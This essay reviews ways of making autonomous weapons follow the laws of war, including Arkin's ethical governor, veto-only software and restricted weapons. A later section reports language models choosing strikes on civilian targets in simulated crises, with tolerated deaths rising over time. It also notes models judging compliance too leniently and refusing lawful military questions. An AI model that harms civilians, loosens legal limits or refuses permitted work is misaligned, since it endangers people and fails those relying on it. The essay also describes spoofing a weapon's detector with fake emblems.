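**Evidence.** The robot's recognition system gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each class, and the robot may treat an object as identified only if λ reaches τ. The governor combines these results with maps and mission orders to produce short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It puts them on a shared list, which it recalculates every time the robot proposes an attack.

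**Prohibitions.** Each legal rule is a database record containing the rule's origin, a description that people can read, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. Rules from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory and can be changed only with special permission from two people. Rules of engagement for the current mission are stored in short-term memory. The governor tests all the active prohibitions first and ends the process if any of them comes out true, meaning that the attack would break that rule.

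**Obligations.** At least one active obligation must then evaluate to true, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The robot may therefore fire only if its orders require that kind of attack, whereas a soldier may often fire on a lawful target without a specific duty to do so.

**Civilian harm.** The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target within a set limit on harm.

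A component called the lethality permitter blocks the weapon if the attack fails any test. The robot then resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule stopped the attack, so that planning software or a commander can try something else.

In short, if H is the expected harm from the chosen strike and L is the limit for that target, the governor permits an attack only if

λ ≥ τ, and no prohibition is true, and at least one obligation is true, and H ≤ L.

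A person can also stop an attack that the software would allow. Two people together can overrule the software's refusal, and military lawyers then receive a message so they can review the attack afterwards.

The order of the tests makes the governor cautious, because failing any one of them prevents an attack. But the tests offer less protection than they appear to, because they all use the same list of statements. If the recognition system wrongly labels a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the prohibition on attacking civilians evaluates to false, the obligation to attack combatants may evaluate to true, and the harm estimate leaves the farmer out of the civilian casualties. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm has the robot notify friendly troops so that they can take a prisoner, but this also depends on correct recognition.

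### Estimating and limiting civilian harm

To run the search, Arkin's team gave each weapon made-up properties. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a chain gun had a 2% chance of success and endangered non-combatants within one foot. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance of success and endangered non-combatants within 20 feet. A 500-pound guided bomb had a 90% chance but endangered non-combatants within 2,000 feet.

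The software starts with the most effective weapon. It finds the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it adds up the expected deaths and damage to buildings, then keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the software does not permit the attack.

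A table determines how much is too much. Someone rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5, and the governor looks up the expected collateral damage:

| Military necessity | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| 2 | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| 3 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
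| 5 (highest) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The team described these values as purely hypothetical, so they should not be read as a proposal for real operations. In the bottom row, however, no amount of civilian harm blocks an attack on a target rated 5, so the proportionality test does not apply to the targets that commanders most want to destroy. The legal rule has no such exception, and a designer could fix the problem by adding a column for extreme harm in which every attack is blocked.

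The search also does not always minimise civilian harm, because it stops once it finds the least harmful position for the most effective weapon that passes. It does not go on to test smaller weapons that would endanger fewer people.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in a flight simulator with an uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two of the guided bombs. The aircraft flew a set route, searching for enemy troops, vehicles and tanks inside two kill zones. The underlying control software proposed an attack on every enemy target the aircraft identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. The targets had a military necessity of 2, which allows low collateral damage at most.

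In the first case the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor produces four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The database holds a prohibition with this formula:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means identified with enough certainty. Both parts of the prohibition are true, so it applies and the gate blocks the attack. The governor does not go on to check the obligations or estimate the harm.

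The convoy is a harder case because it has stopped close to a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack, so the software searches for a position from which to release the bomb. It rejects a position from which the bomb would damage the hospital. It also has to avoid damaging the flats, because the necessity rating allows little harm. Once it finds a position that spares both buildings, it permits the attack, even though the strike may still kill the people in the taxi.

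Those possible deaths do not in themselves make the strike disproportionate. It is less clear that the software searched thoroughly enough for an alternative. Because the bomb passed, the team's algorithm did not need to check the missiles. On the made-up figures, four missiles would have about a 59% chance of success if each shot were independent, compared with 90% for one bomb, but they would threaten civilians over a far smaller area. A commander might reasonably choose either, but the duty of precautions calls for comparing them. The search also leaves out the option of waiting. The taxi was parked, and a person might have given the driver ten minutes to leave.

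These runs show that the logic does what its designers intended. They do not test whether a robot would obey the law better than soldiers, because nobody gave the same cases to human pilots, and the simulated aircraft identified its targets correctly and had the positions of the hospital, the flats and the taxi. Arkin's team called accurate recognition, with a measure of its uncertainty, "a major assumption" of the research.

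### Can the software recognise a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks this assumption hides most of the problem. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems that nobody has built. Sharkey writes that on its own it cannot distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

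He is partly unfair to the prototype when he writes that the governor has no inference engine, because the 2009 version included a simple program for logical reasoning. But that program only combined labels it received from elsewhere, so his main criticism still holds.

Sharkey sees several obstacles to producing the right labels. Cameras and heat sensors might show that something is a person but little else. Even with perfect sensors, programmers would have no usable definition of a civilian, because the 1977 protocol defines one as somebody who is not a combatant and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Soldiers also use broad knowledge of how people behave, which Sharkey suspects may be beyond what computers can calculate. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on hostile radars. It can check a radar signal against its database, but it cannot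 tell a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one that someone has put on top of a school.

Arkin concedes much of this. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his work "baby-steps" and lists target discrimination and the recognition of people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. He expects success "not soon and not easily", but he sees no fundamental scientific barrier and notes that insisting something is impossible does not make it so. He would confine the robots to narrow, highly specific situations, which he calls bounded morality, and have them work alongside soldiers in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency. He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

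Sharkey was probably too pessimistic about sensing. He thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years, and computer vision has already improved a lot in fourteen. His point about definitions has held up better, because clearer images still don't show what someone intends to do.

Arkin's reply also concedes more than he acknowledges. If the software is reliable only where civilians are few and the targets are familiar, then much of the protection for civilians comes from the choice of place and target, and the design starts to resemble a restricted weapon with some extra checks. That may be a sensible design, but it is much less than a robot that behaves better than soldiers wherever soldiers now fight.

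Sharkey also objects to what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", programmers' habit of naming a piece of code after what they hope it will do. His main example is the "guilt" function in Arkin's wider design, a number that rises each time a person tells the robot that it has broken a rule. Once the number passes a threshold, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. The same criticism applies to the formula in the cemetery case. "TargetDiscriminated" means only that a recognition system gave a high enough score, though the name suggests a fact about the target.

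None of this answers Arkin's evidence about soldiers. Sharkey proposes finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning breaks down, then training them better, monitoring them more closely and holding them to account. Arkin replies that atrocities have persisted despite legislation and better training. Both could be right, because an army can improve its training whether or not it builds the robots. The case for the robots therefore depends on whether they would follow the law better than well-trained troops, rather than better than the angriest units in the survey.

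### Why general rules are hard to program

Schieman (2022), of the U.S. Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that even if recognition worked perfectly, the law would be very hard for software to follow. He does not think the task is impossible, but he thinks people underestimate its difficulty because they are so good at following rules that they do not notice how they do it.

A computer command gives an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0". Some laws are nearly that exact, but others are as general as a moral principle, and a soldier has to work out what they require in a particular place. Many laws also depend on words that have no fixed meaning. The 1977 protocol, for example, requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman notes that the strictness of this rule depends on the word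 "reasonable", whose meaning people learn from the habits of their community.

A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally understood to prohibit assassination in wartime, but a programmer could not derive that from the wording alone. Rules also interact. The 1949 Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In some counterinsurgency campaigns, rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even if they seemed to be giving medical care, because the enemy also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Software that applied both rules would need some way to decide how far the purpose of the first should limit the second.

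The governor's two simulated cases illustrate Schieman's argument. The written description of the cemetery rule forbids attacks on cultural property. The formula is much broader, forbidding attacks on any identified target *near* cultural property. The convoy stood close to a hospital, yet the governor did not treat closeness as a reason to stop, apparently because the hospital rule depended on damage to the building. Either version might be a reasonable order, but somebody had to choose between them, and the choice changed who lived in the simulations. A programmer who turns a legal sentence into a formula is therefore interpreting the law.

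The main advantage of explicit rules is that a military lawyer can read the formula and object to it, but this does not settle disputes among lawyers. In comments published with Park's summary, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston doubts that anyone can reduce the laws of war to "programmable formulae". His colleague Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated debate about distinction and about when civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. A programmer would have to pick a side in that debate before writing the rule.

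Schieman considers the reply that a weapon does not have to understand the law as long as it behaves lawfully. Engineers could train it on many examples of lawful and unlawful attacks without writing down a rule. He has some sympathy for this view, since everyone might be better off with such machines than with human soldiers. But he worries that the machine would learn something that only resembles the rule against targeting civilians, with exceptions that nobody knew about until it encountered an unfamiliar situation.

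The governor's prohibitions are explicit and absolute, which avoids part of this danger but not all of it. If a trained recognition system decides who counts as a civilian, the absolute rule also has hidden exceptions, because it protects only the people the system recognises as civilians, and nobody can list those it will miss.

### Can anyone compute proportionality?

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from an attack that someone has already decided to make, by choosing a better munition or aiming it differently. The U.S. military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". The hard problem is whether to attack at all. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children. The right software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50, but it would not show whether the target was worth 50 children's lives. Sharkey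 thinks this judgement is subjective and belongs to a commander who can answer for it.

The governor solves the easy problem by searching through weapons and positions. It does not work out an answer to the hard one. People decided beforehand how important each type of target was and how much harm it could justify, and the governor looks up their decision in a table. Critics are right that a table cannot weigh lives against military advantage, but the design does not need it to. Schmitt and Thurnher's defence of autonomous weapons also depends on people making this judgement beforehand.

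These stored judgements can go out of date. A convoy rated 2 in the morning might deserve a 4 by noon if it turns out to be carrying the only bridging equipment for an enemy assault, or a 1 if the assault has already failed. Someone who knew this would have to give the governor a new rating. The governor also applies the table to each strike separately, so ten strikes could each cause "low" harm and together kill many people for very little gain. A designer could add a running total, but would then have to set a limit for it too.

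There is also no agreed way to decide what "low" should mean. One honest commander could set the limit at one death and another at ten, and the software would apply either figure with equal precision. Arkin argues more generally that a robot does not need a human's full moral faculties to outperform soldiers. That is a fair point about consistency, since a fixed limit does not rise after a difficult week of fighting, but it doesn't help decide where to set the limit.

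The table is easiest to defend if commanders set the limits so low that almost anyone would call the permitted attacks proportionate, and have the weapon refer everything else to a person or give up the attack. They would forgo some lawful attacks. (Veto-only software goes further and does not weigh proportionality at all.) If commanders instead set each limit at the most that the law might allow, they would be relying on a few categories to decide the cases lawyers disagree on most.

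### Language models as legal checkers

Arkin's team had to write every rule as a formula, but a language model can read the rules in ordinary English, along with a military manual and a description of the situation. It seems this could avoid some of Schieman's difficulties, and researchers have recently begun to test how well it works.

Current models answer most questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The weakest model scored about 81%, and the best two reached 95.4%. But a weapon would have to do much more than answer questions like these. In one of them, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions,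 so a model can choose it without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

A model that knows the rules may still break them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three models played the governments of fictional countries and chose their actions from a fixed list that included strikes on a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in about a sixth of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in two-thirds. The expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models were playing national leaders rather than checking someone else's attack, and they are well behind the best current ones. Even so, the increase in tolerated harm is worrying, because Arkin's case depends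 on machines staying steady in situations where people don't.

The most relevant test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked what a commander should do. Three experts in military law had written checklists of what the law required. Claude Opus 4.6's answers complied with the law in 92% of the instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro's in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 85%. Large models with downloadable weights scored between 76% and 82%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27%.

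The three language models that applied the experts' checklists were also among the nine being scored, and they came first, second and fourth. They may simply be the better models, but scores from a panel of military lawyers would have been more convincing.

Li and colleagues found that most violations happened because a model failed to identify that a rule applied, not because it identified the rule and ignored it. Models also did better when they reasoned step by step before answering. Both results suggest combining the models with Arkin's approach, so that a fixed list makes the model check each prohibition in turn, but none of these studies tried this.

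A small weapon may not be able to run a good model. Li and colleagues ran three models on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for battlefield hardware, and the models kept to the law in only 31% to 38.5% of instances. Compressing the models to save memory lowered this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, against a target of five. A munition could consult a larger model over a radio link, but the enemy will try to jam that link. Small models are improving quickly, so these scores will not hold for long.

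The direction of a checker's mistakes matters as well as their number. A lenient checker in a weapon would approve attacks that a lawyer would stop, while an over-strict one would mostly miss opportunities for lawful attacks. Outside the military, *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with legal experts in judging whether descriptions of AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. The best model came within one point of the experts' median score in all but 7 of 120 cases. But some models were more lenient than the experts, even though the researchers had written the instructions to discourage this. Johns and colleagues found that some models were too strict and refused to answer questions about lawful attacks, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Such refusals would not harm civilians if they kept the weapon from firing.

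This work weakens some of the older objections. Sharkey was right that nobody could write a definition of a civilian in code, but a language model can work without one. The best models can also handle many of the vague and interacting rules that Schieman describes, at least in written tests. None of these tests shows that they can do this from a camera image, because all of them describe the facts in words. Someone has already established that the building is a hospital and that the people inside are patients. Li and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they removed parts of the description, and a drone's view of a street leaves out far more.

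Arkin's own standard also remains untested. Li and colleagues compared the models only with one another, and human officers might do better or worse than an 8% violation rate on the same 136 situations.

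## Would software that only vetoes clearly unlawful attacks be better?

Arkin's governor has to assess whether a whole attack is lawful, and so does a language model used as a legal checker. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose that software in a weapon do much less. A person would choose the target through the military's normal process, and the weapon's only decision would be to abort if it unexpectedly detected something the law protects.

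They call this MinAI, for "minimally-just" AI. Three things would trigger it: protective emblems such as the red cross, sites such as hospitals whose positions were loaded in advance, and signs of surrender, including radio beacons. An earlier version of the paper, by Scholz and Galliott in *AI in Weapons*, adds "potentially" anyone who is hors de combat. MaxAI, at the other end of their scale, would work out everything that is ethically permitted or required. They treat Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at it.

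They were answering a 2017 letter that urged Australia to oppose autonomous weapons. They took it to mean a ban on all AI in weapons, which would rule out a missile that could recognise a Red Cross building and turn away. But a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would still allow MinAI, because a person chooses the target.

### How it differs from the ethical governor

| | Ethical governor | Veto-only software |
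|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The robot, within zones and orders that people set | A person, before launch |
| Rules in the code | Prohibitions, obligations and limits on civilian harm, updated for each mission | A short, fixed list of things not to attack |
| What the software must interpret | Whether the target is an enemy, whether orders require the attack and how much harm is acceptable | Whether an emblem, a listed site or a surrender is present |
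| What happens if it misses something | It may allow an attack that no person chose | It fails to stop an attack that a person chose |

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) set out every combination of right and wrong judgements by the operator and the machine. A protected target is hit only if both miss it. If the operator overlooks a hospital but the software detects it, the veto spares the hospital. If the software misses it too, the outcome is the same as without the software. Devitt and colleagues therefore call the veto a safety net.

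The veto can also stop a lawful attack by mistake. Its proponents expect this to be infrequent, but the consequences could be worse than a lost opportunity. If the veto stops a missile meant for a tank that is firing on friendly troops, some of those troops may die.

Galliott and Scholz overstate what MinAI can do when they write that it "will not take active lethal or nonlethal action against protected persons". A weapon with veto software will still kill protected people when neither the operator nor the software notices them.

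### An ambulance arrives after launch

Suppose a commander approves a missile strike on an ammunition lorry parked in a farmyard. Staff check recent drone pictures and the list of protected sites, find nothing nearby, and load the lorry's position and image into the missile. The flight takes four minutes. In the third minute an ambulance with a red cross on its roof pulls up beside the lorry to collect an injured driver.

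About twenty seconds before impact, the missile's camera gets a clear view of the yard. The software draws a box around each object it recognises. The box around the red cross falls inside the box around the ambulance, so the software infers that the cross is on the ambulance. It then checks the target file for any mention of a protected vehicle. It finds none, so the missile steers to a patch of empty ground that the planners picked beforehand and logs what it detected.

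The software never has to weigh the lorry against the people in the ambulance, but somebody still has to decide how near the ambulance must be for the software to veto the strike. If the ambulance had stopped 60 metres away, a strike with a small warhead might have been lawful and one with a large warhead might not. A designer who sets the radius at 20 metres, or at 200, has made a judgement about proportionality in advance.

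The veto also depends on the sensor. Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, as many militaries do, and a missile's infrared seeker would have the same problem. Dust and cloud can also hide the emblem from an ordinary camera.

### Most civilians carry no emblem

If the farmer's family had driven into the yard in a pickup truck, nothing would have caused the missile to abort. The law protects civilians whether or not they mark themselves, so the absence of a veto is very weak evidence that an attack is lawful.

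This limits how much harm the veto could prevent. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. It found that human error caused the vast majority, with attackers either not noticing civilians near the target or mistaking civilians for fighters. In August 2021, an American strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and several other civilians, including children, who do not wear emblems. One of Galliott and Scholz's own examples, a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it, also falls outside their list, because a train is not an emblem, a listed site or a surrender.

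The veto could still do a lot of good for hospitals. Devitt and colleagues cite the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and several attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. The Kunduz attack and most of those in Yemen were against targets that came up at short notice, when the usual checks work badly. A weapon that carried the list could compare it with its aim point without needing to recognise anything. This is the simplest part of the proposal and looks like the most useful, although lists go out of date when medical teams move into tents or borrowed buildings, and the check would not restrain an army that means to hit a hospital.

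A broader veto might protect some unmarked civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organisation CNA, suggests software that compares new images of a target with those used to estimate civilian harm and flags changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. It also suggests software that detects when operators have started tracking the wrong vehicle. A weapon that aborted on such changes would spare the family in the pickup without identifying them, but it would also abandon many more lawful attacks.

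### Painted crosses and false surrenders

An enemy who knows about the veto can paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Additional Protocol I forbids any improper use of the emblem, and it separately forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection. Galliott and Scholz accept that some fighters will misuse the emblem anyway, but they argue that a false cross is conspicuous, so surveillance may pick it up and staff can ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine.

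They add that the veto responds only to *unexpected* signs. If staff already know that the enemy has painted a cross on the lorry, they decide before launch that the cross doesn't count. The missile then attacks despite the cross, and others can review the logged decision.

That works for tricks that staff discover in time, but not against a crew that hears a drone and unrolls a sheet with a red cross on it. It also lets the people who launch the weapon switch off the veto, and they may be mistaken. The attackers in Kunduz and Yemen believed that the hospitals were military targets. Someone with that belief could record the emblem as a fake, and the veto would then not protect a real hospital. Requiring a second person to agree, as Arkin does for overriding his governor, would reduce this risk.

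Devitt and colleagues suggest that smarter software could detect that a vehicle marked with a red cross has the outline of a tank. That would catch crude fakes, but armies also use armoured ambulances. Software that weighs an emblem against an outline must interpret conflicting evidence, the kind of task Galliott and Scholz wanted to keep out of the weapon.

A false surrender is even easier, since a fighter only has to raise his hands. Staff can seldom know about it before launch, so the rule about unexpected signs hardly helps. A soldier can hold the man at gunpoint and take him prisoner, but a missile can only turn away, and he may then pick up his gun again. If this happened often, commanders would want to disable the part of the veto that covers surrender.

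The design does work well when a signal is ambiguous but not deceptive. A designer can make the weapon break off an attack whenever it detects a white flag, whatever an army takes the flag to mean, because being too cautious usually means losing only one attack.

### What Australian developers have built

Athena AI, made by an Australian company of the same name, is the closest thing to a working version. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, explain that its developers built on Galliott and Scholz's proposal from the start in 2018. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury.

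When Athena AI detects a protected person, it alerts an operator but does not block the weapon, so the operator can ignore the alert. Roberson and colleagues give no figures for how often it misses a protected person or raises a false alarm. Software that can identify people whom soldiers must not attack can also help them find people they may attack, and the Queensland Government's *Athena AI* page also promotes the product for surveillance, target acquisition and faster decisions.

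Evidence on the recognition itself is just as limited. Devitt and colleagues ran a standard object detector on video of a military field hospital, and it marked the red crosses on tents and trucks. Two Australian companies also tested whether a classifier could recognise surrender. The published pictures show it labelling a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These examples were selected and have no error rates, so they show that recognition is possible but not how often it works.

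Better emblems might help more than better software. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes markings that different types of sensor could detect, but it remains a proposal without results. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, though this would not make an ambulance easier for a missile to recognise. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that it would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations so that hackers working for an army know to leave them alone. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft backs Red Cross digital emblem initiative*, reported in July that Microsoft was supporting the next phase.

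Some features of the digital emblem would suit a radio beacon on an ambulance. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, write that the emblem will carry authentication and that anyone must be able to check it without alerting the emblem's owner. A beacon that proved who had issued it would be much harder to fake than a painted cross. But it could also guide an attacker who wanted to hit ambulances. Critics have raised the same danger about the digital emblem, according to *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection*.

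### Would operators grow careless?

Operators may check targets less carefully with the veto in place, though the safety-net argument assumes they won't. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI advice can degrade human judgement, partly through automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. Galliott and Scholz themselves worry that operators who rely on MaxAI will lose their skill at making moral decisions. The same could happen with MinAI, though more slowly because a person still chooses every target.

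A little arithmetic shows who would suffer. Let *p* be the chance that an operator without a veto approves an attack on something protected, *p′* the chance once the operator has come to rely on a veto, and *q* the chance that the software misses what the operator missed. The veto reduces wrongful strikes if

*p′* × *q* < *p*.

If the software misses one marked ambulance in five, operators would have to become more than five times as careless before ambulances were worse off. But for the family in the pickup, *q* is 1 because the software isn't designed to detect them, so any extra carelessness puts them in more danger. The true *q* for ambulances is also probably higher than a laboratory test would suggest, since the dust or darkness that misled the operator may also keep the camera from picking up the ambulance's markings.

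There is little direct evidence on how far *p* would rise. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had trainee Australian officers play a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched clips of about twenty seconds, in which someone appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from Athena AI, and half of these labels were wrong. Fifty-four trainees saw clear clips and another 27 saw blurred ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group, and many trainees stopped trusting them after the first mistake.

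This is mildly reassuring about over-trust, but the trainees were not tired or rushed, and few people would come to rely on labels that were wrong half the time. People would be more tempted to rely on a veto that was usually right. The veto would also act only after launch, so the operator could not catch its mistakes beforehand.

The experiment makes a stronger case for a veto over a warning. In clear clips of a person in military clothing, the researchers' model estimated the chance of a correct decision at about 94% if the person had a rifle and 32% if the person had an oddly shaped camera. The trainees usually shot the person with the camera. Those estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but correct labels made no significant difference. A veto could have stopped the shot even if the gunner ignored a warning, provided the software had recognised the camera.

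### A veto on a weapon that finds its own targets

An army could also put MinAI in an autonomous weapon, such as a loitering munition that searches for anything matching a target profile, but the argument for the software would be much weaker. No person would have looked at the particular target, so the veto would be the main check on a sensor match instead of a second check on a human decision.

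The answer to enemies painting false red crosses would weaken too. A commander who hasn't chosen a particular lorry can't say in advance whether the red cross on it is a known fake. The munition would have to either ignore crosses altogether or spare every vehicle with one, which would encourage the enemy to paint more.

The veto would be more useful on a munition that targets warship radars over open sea, where there are few unmarked civilians. Hospital ships, which use radar and carry red crosses, are among the things there that most need protection. But a munition that only measures radar signals could not detect the crosses. It would also need a camera, or a receiver for the radio signals that some medical ships send to identify themselves.

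## How do deliberately restricted weapons work?

Restricted weapons rely on tight limits set in advance rather than on software that checks each attack. In an early proposal from 2006, John Canning, an engineer at the U.S. Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed that machines attack only weapons and leave any attack on people to human operators.

### Machines against machines

The U.S. military kept an operator in charge of firing each armed unmanned system so that none would kill someone by accident. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning complained that this left an operator "welded" to every machine, which hurt performance and made the systems too expensive to use in large numbers.

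Canning proposed that armed robots find and destroy enemy weapons automatically without aiming at the people using them. A robot might first warn a gun crew over a loudspeaker or drive them off with a non-lethal weapon, then destroy the gun they had abandoned. If commanders wanted to attack a person, an operator would take remote control by turning down what he called a "dial-a-level" setting for autonomy.

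Restricting a machine to targeting weapons, not the people using them, is stricter than the law requires. Canning quotes an Air Force lawyer who thought that in many situations forces could lawfully attack a soldier, the soldier's gun or both. Canning also argued that the military had already accepted machines that target "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". His examples included the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot air-defence system and a mine that fires torpedoes at submarines.

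Targeting weapons rather than people works best against incoming missiles, because nobody is inside them. Warships and tanks have crews, and Canning accepted that people would still die as a secondary effect of attacks on weapons. The distinction between weapon and person almost disappears with a rifle, because a shot that destroys it will probably hit the person holding it. Carrying a rifle also doesn't make someone a combatant, since farmers and police officers carry them too. Limiting attacks to the ICRC's preferred targets, such as missiles, military radars and warships, is a more practical version of the same restriction.

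### Where the limits go

Target type is only one possible limit. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sort the possible limits into three groups:

- limits on the weapon itself, such as its targets, area, operating time and explosive effect, plus mechanisms that shut it down
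- control of the surroundings, mainly by keeping civilians out
- human supervision while the weapon is running.

The restrictions all compensate for the user's uncertainty about each strike. Boulanin and colleagues tried out combinations of them on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that some combination is always necessary, but that the right one depends on the case.

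A rough formula shows why combining limits is so effective. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, *A* the area in square kilometres, *T* the operating time in hours and *p* the chance that a civilian vehicle triggers the weapon. The expected number of wrongful matches is then about

*r* × *A* × *T* × *p*.

A munition searches a district of 100 square kilometres for three hours, with one civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour. If each vehicle has a 2% chance of fitting the target profile, the commander should expect about six wrongful matches. Restricting the same munition to one square kilometre for fifteen minutes reduces the expected number to 0.005, or one wrongful match in 200 such missions. The reduction would usually be smaller in practice, because the commander would choose a road, and roads have more traffic than the average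 field. Waiting for a gap in the traffic would also help, because it lowers the traffic rate, *r*.

### Target type

A target profile never perfectly matches the intended type of target. The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, illustrated this with mines in a 2019 paper. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, including a child. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms to set it off, so nearly everyone on foot is too light to trigger it, but it will still destroy a tractor or a school bus.

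Narrowing the profile lowers *p*, but if the profile is too exact, the weapon will fail to recognize real targets whose signals differ slightly from the stored pattern. A cruder profile matches more of these targets but also more civilian objects, so the weapon needs tighter limits on where and when it can operate.

Boulanin and colleagues would not rely on a profile alone, especially one that fits vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians, unless the user can reliably keep every such civilian vehicle out of the area. They add that designers can give the weapon a list of places it must not strike, like the list of protected sites in veto-only software.

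American autonomous weapons have compared each possible target with a library of approved signatures and ignored anything not in it, as former U.S. deputy defense secretary Robert Work explained in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). One was CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine on Canning's list, which the Navy introduced in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, where it used sonar to detect submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the sound. There was almost nothing civilian underwater for it to hit, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. This kept *r* in the formula close to zero, so the mine could safely wait a long time.

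### Area, time and the number of attacks

Limits on area and time reinforce each other, especially when the target can move. In the early 1980s the U.S. Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. In half an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots can go 15 nautical miles in any direction, so the search area is about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour it is about 2,800. Doubling the delay quadruples the area and the number of other ships the missile might find.

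The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 110 kilometres and then search some 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its target library. On a shorter flight, it could use the leftover fuel to search a larger area. According to Work, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, largely because defence leaders worried that it might attack the wrong targets, particularly on longer or wider searches. A radio link to an operator would have helped, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to jam.

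A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the other limits fail, though it does not make a mistake less likely. A loitering munition that destroys itself on its target can carry out only one mistaken attack, while a gun can repeat an error until its ammunition runs out. The ICRC also wants to limit the number of strikes in an operation because civilians may have moved since the commander judged the expected harm proportionate. The limit has to cover the whole operation, because an army that launches a hundred single-use munitions with the same faulty profile can make the same mistake a hundred times.

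### Keeping civilians away

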